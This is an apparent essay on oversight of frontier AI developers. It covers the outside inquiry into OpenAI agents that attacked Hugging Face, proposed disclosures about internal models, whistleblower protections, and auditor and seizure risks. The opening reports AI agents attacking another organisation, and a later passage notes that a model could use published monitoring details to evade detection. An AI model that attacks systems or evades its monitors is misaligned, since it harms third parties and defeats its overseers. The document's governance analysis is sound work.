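After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

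OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators eventually reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' activity instead of about 285, and they substantially revised their report after each return visit. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the extra data, but the investigators could not have insisted on it.

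Three weeks before the last visit ended, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The inquiry met some of those conditions.

| What METR thought investigators need | What they got at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
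| Complete records | Slightly over 90% of the relevant agent activity, by their estimate |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data | No investigation of how training had produced the behaviour, which was out of scope |

The agreed scope also excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another breach. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* reports that the investigators agreed to answer seven questions. Six followed METR's published framework, and one came from OpenAI.

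OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work but could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to thirty extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also let them say whether it had removed anything important without the report acknowledging the removal, and they said it had not. This safeguard is useful because OpenAI could not secretly remove an important finding without making their statement false.

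Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. That concern affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require this. Cotra also argued that such access should not depend on a company's discretion.

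### What developers could disclose about internal models

State laws require reports on internal use but leave much of their content open. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose 15 disclosures about models' capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. They include models that are also available to the public, if a company uses them for sensitive internal work such as AI research or generating training data. They give priority to four questions:

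- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones in relevant areas?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the process for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. A company could immediately tell auditors how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay.

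Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a company moving much of its computing power to internal research might make competitors hurry, so they would give exact figures only to regulators or people bound by confidentiality agreements. They also distinguish alignment methods from safeguards. Publishing how a company trains a model to behave well will generally not expose specific weaknesses, but publishing how it monitors the model might help an attacker, or the model itself, avoid detection.

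The proposal does not solve the problem of verifying the reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later compare the reports with the facts. This seems too optimistic when a truthful report could delay a profitable model, since a written record deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the truth. They do call for more outside access to internal models. They also concede that forcing companies to publish bad findings might discourage them from looking for any, which is a good reason to let reviewers keep some criticism confidential while the company fixes the problem.

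### What staff may say

Auditors and regulators mostly see what a company shows them, so they may depend on staff to tell them what is missing. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

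Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

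High stakes could not have justified these terms. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already protected OpenAI's methods, and the ban on criticism also covered opinions based entirely on public facts. Because the ban was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of a contract or had nothing to complain about.

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that the company had used similar terms. He wrote that it had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He also regretted that some agreements had not made clear that people could say they had signed one.

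On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and should use an adequate anonymous channel, if one existed, before going public. They made four demands, which California's later law meets only in part.

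| What the letter asked companies to do | What SB 53 provides |
| --- | --- |
| Not ban or punish criticism about risks | Protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to officials or to managers who can act |
| Provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, and lets staff use a state hotline |
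| Support open criticism, including in public | No equivalent |
| Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | No equivalent |

Under the internal channel, the company must update the person who reported a problem every month, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. At a company like OpenAI, whose directors relied heavily on executives for information, the quarterly reports could give the board a source that the chief executive does not control.

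If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A capabilities engineer who notices a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

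Illinois's whistleblower protections begin in 2027. New York's act has none, though the state's general whistleblower law still applies. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect people who report AI dangers, even when no existing law has been broken. Such laws cannot help employees report a project that their company has hidden from them.

### Leaks, capture and seizure

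Every extra person who learns a secret could leak it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. If 1,000 employees know the secret, the chance of a leak is 63.2%, and adding five auditors raises it only to 63.4%. If only five executives know, adding five auditors doubles the chance from 0.5% to 1%. The risk of a leak is therefore a weak argument against outside auditors when a large workforce shares the secret. It is a stronger argument when few people know, but closely held secrets also most need an outside check, because few people are in a position to object.

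Reviewers can reduce the danger by working on the company's premises or limiting who can see sensitive information. At METR, only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. These precautions matter because reviewers can be attacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information.

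Auditors may also become too friendly with the companies they examine. Illinois bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still hires the auditor, who may hope for more work. Refusing payment, as METR does, solves only part of this problem, because a company can still stop inviting auditors who criticise it.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI audits involve more judgement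 than measuring pollution does, but governments could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way.

Companies may fear governments more than auditors. Officials who learn about a powerful model might try to take it, or use it to spy on citizens or strengthen their own power. The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude makes this a reasonable concern. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the US president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to bring AI development under government control, although how far the act allows this is disputed. Reporting to a US state instead offers limited protection, because California may pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York may pass both incident reports and summaries on internal use to other agencies.

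A company can reduce this danger by reporting what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, without handing over the weights or training methods. Staying silent also does little to protect it from seizure, because officials can already judge roughly how capable its models are from its products and public announcements. Legislators could also limit how agencies use the reports and who may receive them.

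If a government took over AGI development, its project would need checks too. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with the legal power to block important decisions, internal auditors, and a channel for anonymous employee complaints, in which a representative speaks for the employee until the complaint is resolved. Congress would have to give the board its authority, and would be wise to do so before any takeover, since the people running a secret project would have little reason to ask for a board that could stop them.
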